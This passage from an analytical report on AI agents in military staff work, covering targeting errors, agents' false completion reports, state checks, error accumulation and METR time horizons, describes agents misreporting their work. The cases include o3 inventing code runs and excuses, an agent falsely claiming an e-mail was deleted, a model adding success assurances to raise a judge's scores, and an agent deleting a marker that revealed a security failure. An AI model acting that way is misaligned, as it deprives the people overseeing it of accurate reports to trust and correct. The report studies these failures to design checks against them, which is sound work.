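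An agent would need evidence from outside the official target record to catch the error. For Minab, that evidence existed in the analyst's note, in commercial images and in the school's publicly visible everyday activity. Software is well suited to searching many systems for every mention of one location, which people find tedious. An agent given that task several weeks before the war might well have found the note. But someone would first have had to connect the agent to the system that held the note, and the planners had gone seven years without the note because they lacked such a connection.

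A simple software rule that held back every target whose last verified image was more than two years old might have worked without any language model. But it could also have held back many legitimate targets. If 400 of the 1,000 targets had old images, staff would have had to re-examine all 400 to find one school. Commanders who had already bypassed warnings about old data could also have switched off the rule.

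Mistaken identity is harder for an agent to catch, but the Kunduz hospital strike was an exception. Headquarters had both the hospital's coordinates and the no-strike list that contained them, and the crew had given about a minute's notice. Software can compare coordinates with a list in less than a second. The only manual step would have been for the radio operator to type in the coordinates, because the aircraft's data link was down.

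In Kabul, no list could have shown whether the Corolla was a threat. The analysts already suspected the car, so their reports would have described its journey as suspicious. An agent asked to explain the driver's behaviour from those reports might have produced a coherent account of a planned attack, just as the chatbot's account of the Chinese ship included a nuclear cargo. Said recommended a separate team to challenge the analysts' interpretation. An agent could do part of this work if the staff asked it for innocent explanations of each stop and for evidence that would distinguish them from an attack. It might have suggested finding out who owned the car. It would not have noticed the child unless it had access to the video and could interpret it reliably.

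Agents could help most by passing on warnings. When MSF called about a hospital under fire in Kunduz, software with access to the record of current strikes could have matched the call with the gunship in seconds. But an agent could also lose a less obvious warning. In the mission analysis tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, models left out important points far more often than they got them wrong. An agent condensing the files on a thousand targets into a short briefing could easily drop a remark such as "new wall, use of building unclear". A safer design would have ordinary software copy every such remark, unchanged, beside the target it concerns, and block a strike on that target until a named officer has responded. Commanders could still overrule the remark, but they would have to read it first, and investigators would know who had made the decision.

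## Agents that report work they have not done

A warning beside a target protects a school only if it reaches the target file. An agent may fail to copy the warning there and still report that it did. This is a false completion report, an agent's statement that it did or checked something when it did not, whatever the cause. An officer could have checked the invented cargo of the Chinese ship against the manifest, because it was a false statement about the world. A false completion report is about the agent's own work, so the officer has to check the target file or a log of what the agent did.

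*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines 339 claims that programming agents made to developers and, when challenged, admitted were false or unsupported. These claims illustrate the main forms of misreporting.

| Form | Example from programming | Equivalent in a headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| The action never ran | An agent listed a button's help text among "7 locations updated" but had not added it | An agent reports sending an order to six units but never sent it to the engineers |
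| The action ran and failed | An agent ran a routine to create missing database tables, but the routine discarded every command | The supply system rejects a fuel request because of an invalid unit code |
| The action ran on the wrong object | An agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the change to the wrong repository | An agent corrects last week's route map instead of today's |
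| The agent had no result for the check it claimed | An agent kept only the line showing that a tool had looked at 236 files, then reported "All clean" | An agent reports no match on the no-strike list after its search failed to connect |

Few of the 339 claims were complete inventions. Most (69 percent) overstated what real work had achieved, while 6 percent misstated the result of a check and 4 percent misstated which actions had taken place. Mixing real work with overstatement makes these reports harder to question, because an officer who looks into one will find real changes and tests. However, the sample contains only claims that a developer noticed and the agent conceded, so it may not reflect how common each kind of misstatement is overall.

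### Why agents report success

One cause is a tool error that looks like success. A supply system may return "request received" and reject the request a minute later, or return an error message among a thousand lines of routine output. As with the fuel estimate, the record so far looks successful, so the model continues it with a report of success. yurukusa (2026) collects user complaints about a related fault in Claude Opus 4.8, though Anthropic has not confirmed the fault. Users reported that when one of several simultaneous tool calls failed, the software cancelled the others and the model invented the missing results.

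Lost context can have the same effect. A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software shortens or summarises the older parts. If the summary keeps the plan to notify six units but drops the message that one of them was unreachable, nothing in the remaining text contradicts a report that all six have been notified. It is hard to tell how often this happens. Tang, Chen and colleagues analysed 20,574 real programming sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) and could not determine the cause of about half the inaccurate reports they found.

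Training may also reward agents for appearing to finish tasks. Developers improve agents by having them attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that score well. If a grader gives credit for a confident statement that everything works, training reinforces making such statements as well as doing the work. Tang and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. Yang and colleagues cite a more direct example, Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to simulate the output of tools. The model began adding assurances of success to that output. This raised its scores from the judge but did not make the simulation more accurate.

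This can only happen if graders are easy to mislead, and many are. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) asked five language models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge rated the false one as more suspicious 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The judges favoured confident closing messages whatever the outcome, and giving them the full task specification did not help much. A simple program that looked for telltale words reached about 83 percent. It dropped below 70 percent when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, so a military staff would need its own labelled examples.

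Yang and colleagues got better results than Advani's judges by giving a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the agent's log and a procedure for comparing each claim with the log. The model found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model whether the report contained any unfaithful claims, it found 60 percent. The improvement over Advani's judges probably comes partly from the newer model and partly from the narrower question.

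### From o3 to the agents of 2026

The problem became widely known in April 2025, when Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code, but it repeatedly claimed to have run some. When asked for a prime number, it gave a number that was not prime and described the program it had supposedly used to test it. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. When users objected, it often invented an excuse, such as a copying mistake.

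Transluce suspected that lost context was one reason o3 invented actions. OpenAI's software discarded the model's private reasoning after each answer, so when a user asked where a number had come from, the model had no record of it. The researchers used human testers and other models to search for such failures, so their examples don't measure how often o3 invented actions in ordinary use.

When an agent has real tools, its reports can be checked against the system it acted on. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents e-mail accounts, files and chat channels, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One researcher sent an agent called Ash a fictional password and then pressed it to delete the e-mail. Ash, which had no tool for deleting e-mail, eventually reset its own e-mail program and reported that the secret was gone, but its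 owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Another agent later repeated the false claim when it put Ash on a list of offenders for having "accessed and deleted" confidential information. The researchers were looking for vulnerabilities and did not estimate how common they are.

Advani estimated how often agents claim success after failing, using 9,876 recorded customer-service tasks by eight models. A program compared the final state of the database with the correct one, and 1,730 tasks had failed. In 36 percent of those failures, the agent's last message claimed success. The share ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason in writing that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Advani classified the messages by keyword, and the classifications matched those of human readers in 91.5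 percent of a sample of 200.

It is more useful for an officer to know how often "done" is true. In the retail tasks, agents succeeded 78 percent of the time and falsely claimed success in nearly half of their failures. Assuming they also claimed success every time they succeeded, "done" was true about 88 percent of the time. Hearing "done" therefore raises the officer's confidence from 78 to 88 percent, which is still far too low for a change to a no-strike list. In the telephone-support tasks, where agents falsely claimed success in only 3 percent of their failures, the same calculation gives 99.6 percent.

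A similar problem occurs in real programming work. In a random sample of 435 work reports, Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37 percent, and three or more in 13 percent. These figures include faulty technical explanations, so the share of reports that falsely claim work was completed must be somewhat lower. The sessions date from early 2026, and most used Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced.

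### Whether the rates are falling

Invented tool use of the kind Transluce found has probably become much rarer in the best models. Anthropic tests for it by giving a model a task without the tool it needs. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarises the results in the system card (the developer's report on a model's behaviour and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview avoided inventing a result 84.8 percent of the time, compared with 26.0 percent for Opus 4.6 and 35.1 percent for the older Opus 4.5. Such a test is easy to grade because, as *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out, a reported success on an impossible task can't be genuine.

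The evidence on tasks that an agent can perform is less encouraging. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a post on the blog thezvi, lists failures from that model's system card. For example, the model claimed to be watching over code changes when it wasn't, and it made up a verification. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many serious misconduct flags as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, but the flags cover many kinds of behaviour besides false reports.

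Tang and colleagues followed developers' real use of coding agents from February 2025 to April 2026. Developers complained less often per message over that period, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of their complaints, so false reports may have become either more or less frequent. The growing share may partly reflect a shift toward command-line agents, which take on larger tasks with less supervision and produce a higher proportion of inaccurate reports. The increase was not statistically significant among command-line agents alone or among agents inside code editors alone. The study also missed every false report that a developer believed.

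No published series measures the same tasks with the same method from 2025 to the latest models. Task design can also change the result greatly. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), some agents had to output a marker when they finished. Only 1.6 percent of those runs ended with a premature claim of completion, while 22.7 percent ended without the marker. A missing marker wastes a staff's time but is much less likely to mislead it than a premature claim.

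### The reports commanders rely on

Military personnel often act on reports from others before anyone can check them. Units rate their personnel, equipment and training, and higher headquarters use the ratings to decide which unit to send. When a company reports that it has crossed a river, the artillery learns where it must no longer fire. Commanders use supply reports to decide how far a column can go, and strike reports to decide whether infantry can safely pass a position that held a machine gun an hour ago.

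Agents have begun to write spot reports, which are short accounts of something a unit has just observed. MeriTalk reports that a Pentagon team built a Spot Report Agent for the White House's World Cup task force, which included military, FBI and Coast Guard personnel. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the team, said the agent cut the process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, but he gave no figure for accuracy. Some of the saved time was surely typing, but if the rest had been spent calling the person who saw the event, losing that call would matter a good deal.

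Soldiers have also filed false reports, about enemy dead in Vietnam and about routine matters such as training. Wong and Gerras (2015), in *Lying to Ourselves*, spoke with groups of officers across the US Army and concluded that untruthfulness was common and that the institution encouraged it. The main reason was that the Army demanded more than units could do. An earlier study had counted 297 days of mandatory training that company commanders had to fit into 256 available days. Headquarters still expected every unit to report compliance, so officers reported it, and many no longer thought of this as lying.

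Some of the resulting falsehoods were minor, such as changing a sergeant's weight on an evaluation or writing off a container of surplus sunglasses. Others came from combat. One officer admitted changing a lieutenant's recorded distance from a bomb blast, because the true distance would have forced the unit to evacuate a leader it needed. Allen notes in *Army's paradox* that the pressure existed both at home bases and on operations. The discussions explain why officers falsified reports, but they can't show what share of reports was false.

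Training agents by rewarding them for reporting completion is uncomfortably similar to rewarding army officers for reporting compliance. But the officers knew the truth, and a commander they trusted could ask them for it in private. An agent that has lost the error message can't disclose the error even when asked. Officers also tended to falsify reports about requirements they considered pointless, while there is no reason to expect an agent's false reports to avoid the important requirements.

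Agents could relieve some of the pressure that Wong and Gerras describe by taking over paperwork, but they could also increase it. An agent can fill in a training record in seconds whether or not the training took place, and a headquarters that receives every form on time has little reason to require fewer.

### One rejected change out of five

Suppose an analyst confirms that a former barracks is now a clinic, and an officer asks an agent to add it to every copy of the no-strike list. Five systems hold a copy: the main database, the targeting platform, the air planners' software, the artillery's fire-control system and an ally's database. The agent sends the new entry to each. Four systems store it and return a record number. The artillery system acknowledges the request, then rejects it a minute later because the coordinates are in the wrong format. By then the agent has reported that the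 clinic is on the list in all five systems.

The officer crosses the job off. Without the report, someone might have telephoned the artillery to make sure. That night a fire-control operator enters a target beside the clinic, and the system gives no warning.

The agent's log might not reveal the problem, because its last entry for the artillery system is a polite acknowledgement. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) explains that such errors are easy to miss because information about a task is scattered between the agent, the software that coordinates it and the outside systems it changes. Here the agent's text and the coordinating software's task list both show five completed updates, and only the artillery system holds the evidence that one failed.

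A state check looks for that evidence by inspecting the result. After all five systems have had time to process the change, an ordinary program searches each one for a protected site at the clinic's position and compares the name, coordinates and category with the original request. It finds no such site in the artillery system. The officer gets a separate line with the time and result for each system, rather than one reassuring sentence, and the line for the artillery system is red.

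The staff then has to decide what to do about the partial update. Banks often have software undo the completed steps of a failed transaction so that their records agree. Undoing the no-strike entries would leave the clinic unprotected in five systems instead of one. The staff should keep the four entries, correct the coordinates for the artillery, and hold artillery fire near the clinic until a search of the fifth system finds the entry. If the agent had honestly reported the partial failure, the staff would have done this straight away. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate older software, argues that a safe failure can be better than a reported success that leaves incorrect records.

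### Checking the result instead of the report

Advani's data weakly suggest that state checks reduce false reports as well as catch them. In the telephone-support tasks, the simulated customer could check on the phone whether the agent's fix had worked, and false claims of success almost disappeared. This evidence comes from only one type of task, with 15 false claims in total, and other differences between the tasks may explain the result.

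A state check has to test for the specific change that the agent reported. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent reported that a corrected program was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had tested the previous version, which was still running. A staff would make the same mistake if it checked only that the artillery system was online and had a no-strike list. The agent that did the work should also not be the only one to check it, because it can falsely report a check as easily as it can falsely report the work.

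Even a check of the final state can miss what an agent did. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), researchers planted a file that ran unwanted code and left a marker if an agent loaded it by mistake. The code ran in 62 trials. The agents wrote about a risk at some point in 46 of those trials, but their final reports mentioned the security problem in only 13. Some reports denied that the code had run. In one trial, GPT-5.6 Luna deleted the marker, so a later inspection would have found nothing wrong, but a separate log of file changes still showed what had happened. For important actions, a staff therefore needs an independent log as well as a check of the result.

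Reports also leave out much that a supervisor would want to know, even when every sentence is true. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) asked the same observer 4,799 questions about the state of 37 tasks, once with the agents' full records and once with only the users' instructions and the agents' reports. The share the observer could answer was 40.7 percentage points lower without the full records. Headquarters staff don't have time to read full records for every task. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) mentions software that links each claim to the tool result supporting it, which would at least let an officer open the record behind an important claim.

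Acknowledgements from the recipient take less effort than state checks but are weaker evidence. In military radio procedure, "roger" means that the operator has received the message, and "wilco" means that the operator will also comply, but neither means that anyone has carried out the order. A readback, in which the recipient repeats the coordinates, also catches copying errors. The artillery system's reply was equivalent to a "roger", but the agent reported it as a completed action. Software could prevent this by allowing the word "complete" only after the receiving system has returned the stored entry.

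For strikes, the equivalent of a state check is battle damage assessment. Analysts first estimate the physical damage, then whether the target can still function, and finally how the loss affects the larger system it belonged to. The assessment should be independent because a pilot or an agent that helped plan the strike has already predicted its success. Even independent assessments can disagree with each other. After the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO said that it had hit 93 Serbian tanks. Newsweek reported a year later that Air Force investigators on the ground had found only 14 destroyed. The investigators may have missed wrecks that the Serbs had removed, but such a large gap shows how much a strike report can depend on who writes it.

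### Actions that leave no quick evidence

Some military actions are easy to check. A search confirms a database entry, a tracking device shows where a truck is, and a gauge shows how much fuel has arrived. Other actions leave evidence that takes days to interpret. A satellite image shows the crater above a buried bunker but not the damage inside. After American bombers hit Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow in June 2025, President Trump said they had obliterated it, but a preliminary intelligence assessment that leaked within days put the setback to Iran's nuclear program at a few months. An agent that reports "target destroyed" an hour after such a strike cannot have a good basis for the claim.

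Jamming and cyber attacks may leave no visible trace. A radar may stop transmitting because the attack worked, or because its crew switched it off to hide it. A submarine may stay silent for days after it receives an order, so the sender cannot quickly tell whether the order arrived. Similarly, in routine maintenance, if an agent records a vehicle brake inspection that no mechanic carried out, the first evidence may be an accident several weeks later.

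Searches that find nothing may be the most dangerous case, because staffs run them constantly before strikes. Suppose an agent reports that it searched 400 intelligence reports for signs of civilians near a target and found none. If it had opened only 40, its result would look the same. The log can show which reports it opened, and a program can reject the result until the agent has opened all 400. Staff can also add a test report that mentions a family living next door and check whether the agent finds it. But if the agent opened all 400 and failed to recognise the word for "kindergarten" in one of them, neither check would necessarily reveal the mistake. A person would have to read the reports the agent dismissed, or at least a sample, before the aircraft took off.

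## How errors accumulate over a long planning task

An agent that misses the word for "kindergarten" in one report makes a mistake in a single step. A plan takes many steps, and most of them build on the result of an earlier one, so a planning agent can get nearly every step right and still produce a bad order.

### Multiplying the steps

The simplest model assumes that the agent gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one wrong step makes the whole plan fail. The chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time has a 70 percent chance of completing the seven steps of the Army's planning process without a mistake (0.95⁷). But each of those steps contains many smaller ones. Mission analysis, for example, requires separate analyses of the orders, the terrain, the enemy and the supplies. Over twenty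 steps, the chance of making no mistakes falls to 36 percent.

The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. At 99 percent accuracy per step, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Raising accuracy to 99.5 percent doubles that to 138 steps. Such a gain seems negligible on a test of short tasks, which is why Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that these tests can make progress look slower than it is.

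This formula may overstate the risk, because many mistakes do no harm and a later step can reveal an earlier mistake. It may also understate the risk, because one mistake can cause others. Richard and colleagues warn that variation measured for a single output behaves differently when each output becomes the next input. A staff can use the formula to see why long tasks are risky, but not to forecast how often its own agent will fail.

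### A checker that makes the same mistakes

An obvious remedy is a second agent that checks each step. If it catches a share c of the errors and the first agent corrects them, an error survives with probability (1 − p)(1 − c), and the whole task succeeds with probability

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]ⁿ

If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time (p) and 80 percent of its errors are caught and corrected (c), one step in a hundred stays wrong instead of five. The chance that all twenty steps end up right rises from 36 percent to 82 percent.

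This calculation assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch any error. But if both agents run on the same model, the checker may misread an abbreviation in a military order the same way the first agent did, and approve the result. Let s be the share of the first agent's errors that the checker would also make. The checker catches none of these, so its chance of catching an error falls from c to c(1 − s).

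| Share of errors the checker also makes | Share of errors it catches | Chance that all twenty steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 percent | 82 percent |
| A quarter | 60 percent | 67 percent |
| Half | 40 percent | 54 percent |
| Three quarters | 20 percent | 44 percent |
| All | None | 36 percent |

Adding more checkers of the same kind helps little. If the agents shared no errors, a second checker would raise the success rate from 82 to 96 percent. If all the agents share half of the errors, a second checker raises it only from 54 to 59 percent, and adding more cannot raise it much above 60.

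The value of s in a headquarters is hard to estimate. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that different models often choose the same wrong answer, so even a checker from another company would probably share some of the agent's errors. It is safer to use a check that works differently, such as a program that adds up the fuel or an engineer who has seen the river.

Checkers also raise false alarms. A checker that flags 5 percent of correct steps will raise, on average, about one false alarm per twenty-step plan. If the first agent then wrongly changes the flagged step, it adds an error that the formula does not include.

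### Toby Ord's half-life

Nobody can say exactly how many steps a plan has, because any step can be split into smaller ones. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) instead measures the length of a task in human working time. He uses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. From the results it calculates an agent's time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes at a stated success rate. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent usually works several times faster.

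Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far it has already come. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, calls this a constant hazard rate. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the 50 percent horizon h works like a half-life, and the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

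If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the formula pⁿ again, with n counting minutes instead of steps. Ord suggests that the formula fits because long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and because agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Under the model, every other horizon can be calculated from the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times as long, the 90 percent horizon about a seventh as long, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. METR's figures for four Claude models can be used to test the 80 percent prediction. The fourth column uses a different model for predicting horizons, which Ord adopted later.

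| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon predicted by constant hazard | 80 percent horizon predicted by declining hazard | METR's 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 9 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 44 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | about 70 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | at least 2 h 25 min | 3 h 6 min |

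The assumption that an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task worked acceptably for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it overestimates the 80 percent horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five, by more than a factor of three. Staff who relied on it would expect Opus 4.5 to have an 80 percent chance of completing a 93-minute task, but the curve implied by METR's two figures for that model puts the chance at about two in three.

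The result for Mythos looks better, but both of its figures are uncertain. METR gave only a lower bound for the 50 percent horizon, so the true gap could be larger. The 80 percent figure comes from a secondhand report, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026). The models were also tested on different task sets, the first two on METR's original set and the last two on a larger one. However, when METR (2026) introduced the larger set in January, the new estimates mostly stayed within the old margins of error.

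### Why the 80 percent horizons are so short

One possible reason is that agents fail disproportionately early in a task. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) withdrew his constant-hazard hypothesis after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The curve's parameter k is 1 if the hazard is constant and below 1 if it falls as the task proceeds. Hamilton's estimates for the agents clustered around 0.6, which gives the predictions in the fourth column. His estimate for people was about 0.37, so people with the same 50 percent horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Even k = 0.6 predicts 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, rather than the measured 27, and Ord says the model puzzles him.

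However, a hazard that falls on average does not prove that any single task gets safer as it goes on. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have one of twenty hours. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, so the tasks that last longer are mostly easy and the average hazard falls. The average curve has a 50 percent horizon of about three and a quarter hours and an 80 percent horizon of 41 minutes, whereas a single half-life with the same 50 percent horizon would predict 63 minutes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kind METR and Hamilton use can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however precisely they are measured.

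METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides good evidence that tasks differ in this way. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If these tasks were equally difficult and the hazard were constant, GPT-5 would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

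Zhao used repeated runs to separate differences between tasks from changes during a task. Two runs of the same two-hour task will both succeed a quarter of the time if an agent has an even chance on every such task, but half the time if it always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails the rest. Zhao's main analyses found no model with a clearly falling hazard, and suggested a rising one for five leading models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the rise disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Zhao had AI assistants do much of the mathematics. The analysis also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued for longer, which no one can confirm from METR's data. Zhao accepts that a long task may be harder for an agent than its human working time suggests.

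The right explanation affects when a staff should step in. If an agent's risk of failure falls as it works, the staff should trust it more after three hours of sound work than at the start. If the risk rises, the staff should trust it less and break long jobs into shorter ones. If the tasks simply differ in how hard they are for the agent, the staff should find out which ones it can do and give the others to people. METR's data support this last explanation best.

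### How much of the gap is measurement

Part of the gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons may come from how METR fits its curve. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, explains that its standard curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks. Agents do sometimes fail these tasks, which flattens the fitted curve, raising the 50 percent horizon and lowering the 80 percent one. Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success lowered the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled its 80 percent horizon, to over two hours.

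A software mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had also lowered 80 percent horizons, and the 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 predates the correction. Errors in the estimated length of tasks lower them too. Fitting other reasonable curves raises the 80 percent horizons of recent models by up to 100 percent. Doubling the figure for Opus 4.5 would give 54 minutes, still well short of 93 minutes, so measurement probably explains some of the gap but not all of it. The failures on short tasks also really happened, so an officer who gives an agent a ten-minute job has no reason to discount them because they distort a curve.

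The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. An agent's horizon can therefore grow from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes is near the top of that range, where a few extra successes or failures could change the estimate a lot.

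METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short. According to Ord, the two standard curves give 99 percent horizons that differ by a factor of twenty. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work, because they come with full instructions and a program can score them. In the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) noticed that agents struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information themselves. Both conditions are normal in a headquarters. A 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks is therefore no evidence that an agent can do 16 hours of mission analysis.

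On 20 November 2026, METR released an updated measurement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The commentator Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI show far shorter horizons on real work. His argument concerns research and software, but planning shares much of the messiness to which he attributes the shorter horizons.

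### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues found that language models made more mistakes when the text they were continuing already contained their earlier mistakes, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They gave the models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so the only difficulty was carrying out a long series of simple steps, such as looking up numbers and adding them to a running total. The multiplication model leaves out this effect because it treats each step as independent of the earlier ones.

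Larger models were just as prone to self-conditioning. Models that reasoned before answering were much less prone to it and completed far longer tasks. Most leading models now reason this way, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem than it was in 2025, but it may return if a staff turns reasoning off to save time.

Language models also damage documents gradually over long editing jobs. In 2026, Microsoft researchers gave 19 models long series of edits in 52 professional fields, pairing each edit with an instruction to reverse it so that the document should have ended up unchanged. Even the best models had corrupted about a quarter of the content by the end. Spread evenly over twenty edits, that would be a loss of about 1.4 percent per edit, which a reviewer who compares only the latest two versions could easily miss. The same risk applies to a staff estimate that an agent updates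 every morning. The staff can reduce it by keeping an untouched original and using ordinary software to list every change since then.

Agents can also recover from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues noticed that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake, while older ones tended to repeat the failed action. But an agent needs some sign that something is wrong before it can recover, and a false assumption about a river doesn't produce an error message the way a program crash does.

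### A million steps without a mistake

The strongest evidence that errors don't have to accumulate is a November 2025 experiment in which researchers at the company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin had small language models solve the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved a 20-disc version, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves, without making a wrong move.

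The researchers gave each model call the current position, a strategy for the puzzle and just one move to make, so earlier mistakes could not build up in the record. They also asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer only when it led every other answer by a set number of votes. They discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong.

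Voting works well when errors are independent. Suppose a model gets 0.2 percent of moves wrong and the winning answer needs a lead of three votes. If there are only two possible answers, the wrong one wins with a probability of about (0.002/0.998)³, or eight in a billion. Over a million moves, the chance of even one mistake is less than 1 percent. Without voting, the model would make about 2,000 mistakes on average. But if the model usually prefers the wrong move in even one position, voting will choose that move almost every time.

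The puzzle also differs from the long tasks METR has in mind. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. The Hanoi moves must be made in order, but each is a small separate problem once the model has the strategy and the current position. The researchers had already done the hard part by dividing the task into steps that each have a single right answer.

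Some planning work can be divided in the same way. An agent can go through a higher headquarters' order one paragraph at a time and list the tasks and limits in it. Several runs can vote on each paragraph, which would remove most random misreadings. The same method could also check whether the plan assigns a unit to every task in that order. Ordinary software gives the right answer for fuel, distances, coordinates and timetable clashes without a vote.

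Voting is much less useful for deciding what the enemy will do, where to accept risk or whether an assumption is sound. A program cannot confirm the answers to these questions, and many runs of one model may agree only because they share its tendencies. Voting also cannot settle a question that nobody has asked. In MA-Bench, the test of mission analysis, models did worst on judgments that no document stated. Dividing the documents into smaller pieces would not supply those judgments, and could make them harder to reach because a conclusion may depend on two facts in different pieces.

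### One wrong assumption about a ford

For example, a brigade might have to cross a river in November to reach a town by dawn. An engineer measured the river's depth in August and reported that vehicles could ford it at Site B, but autumn rain has since raised the water by a metre. During mission analysis, an agent lists "ford at Site B passable" as a fact and leaves out the measurement date.

| Planning step | What happens to the assumption | Who might catch it |
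|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | The agent turns an old measurement into a fact | An engineer who asks when anyone last measured the depth |
| Course of action development | Two of the three candidates cross at the ford | A planner who wants to know why so few use a bridge |
| Course of action analysis | The wargame gets the brigade across in two hours | The officer playing the enemy, or one who asks about the weather |
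| Course of action comparison | A candidate with the ford wins on speed | An officer who checks which facts the ranking depends on |
| Course of action approval | The commander sees a brief promising a two-hour crossing | The commander, by asking what has to be true for this to work |
| Orders production | The order sends the brigade's bridging equipment to another unit | The engineer company that has to give up its bridge |

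The plan can fail even if every later step is done correctly. The wargame correctly calculates how long vehicles would take to cross if the ford were passable, and the faster plan correctly ranks higher in the comparison. A checking agent that compares the order with the approved course of action will find that they match. By then the ford appears in half a dozen documents, all of which rely on the same single line from mission analysis.

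A human staff could make the same mistake but would have several chances to catch it, because different people with different knowledge work on each step. If the six chances in the table were independent and each had a 30 percent probability of success, the staff would catch the error 88 percent of the time. That figure is probably too high, because officers read the same brief and defer to the same commander, so their checks are not fully independent. If an agent completes all six steps in twenty minutes and one officer reads the finished order, the probability of catching the error is only 30 percent.

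The table also shows why errors are easier to fix early. In mission analysis, the engineer only has to correct one line and perhaps send a patrol to measure the river. After the order has gone out, the brigade needs a new plan and has to get its bridge back. The staff should therefore stop the agent after mission analysis and have a named officer check the facts and assumptions, each with its source and date, before any planning starts. Ordinary software can carry the dates into every later document and record which documents depend on the ford.

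If someone finds the error late, the staff has to redo everything that depends on it, not just replace "ford" with "bridge" in the order. The agent should redo this work from a record that leaves out the old plans, because it may route the brigade back through Site B if they are still in its memory.

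## Agents that misread a commander's intent

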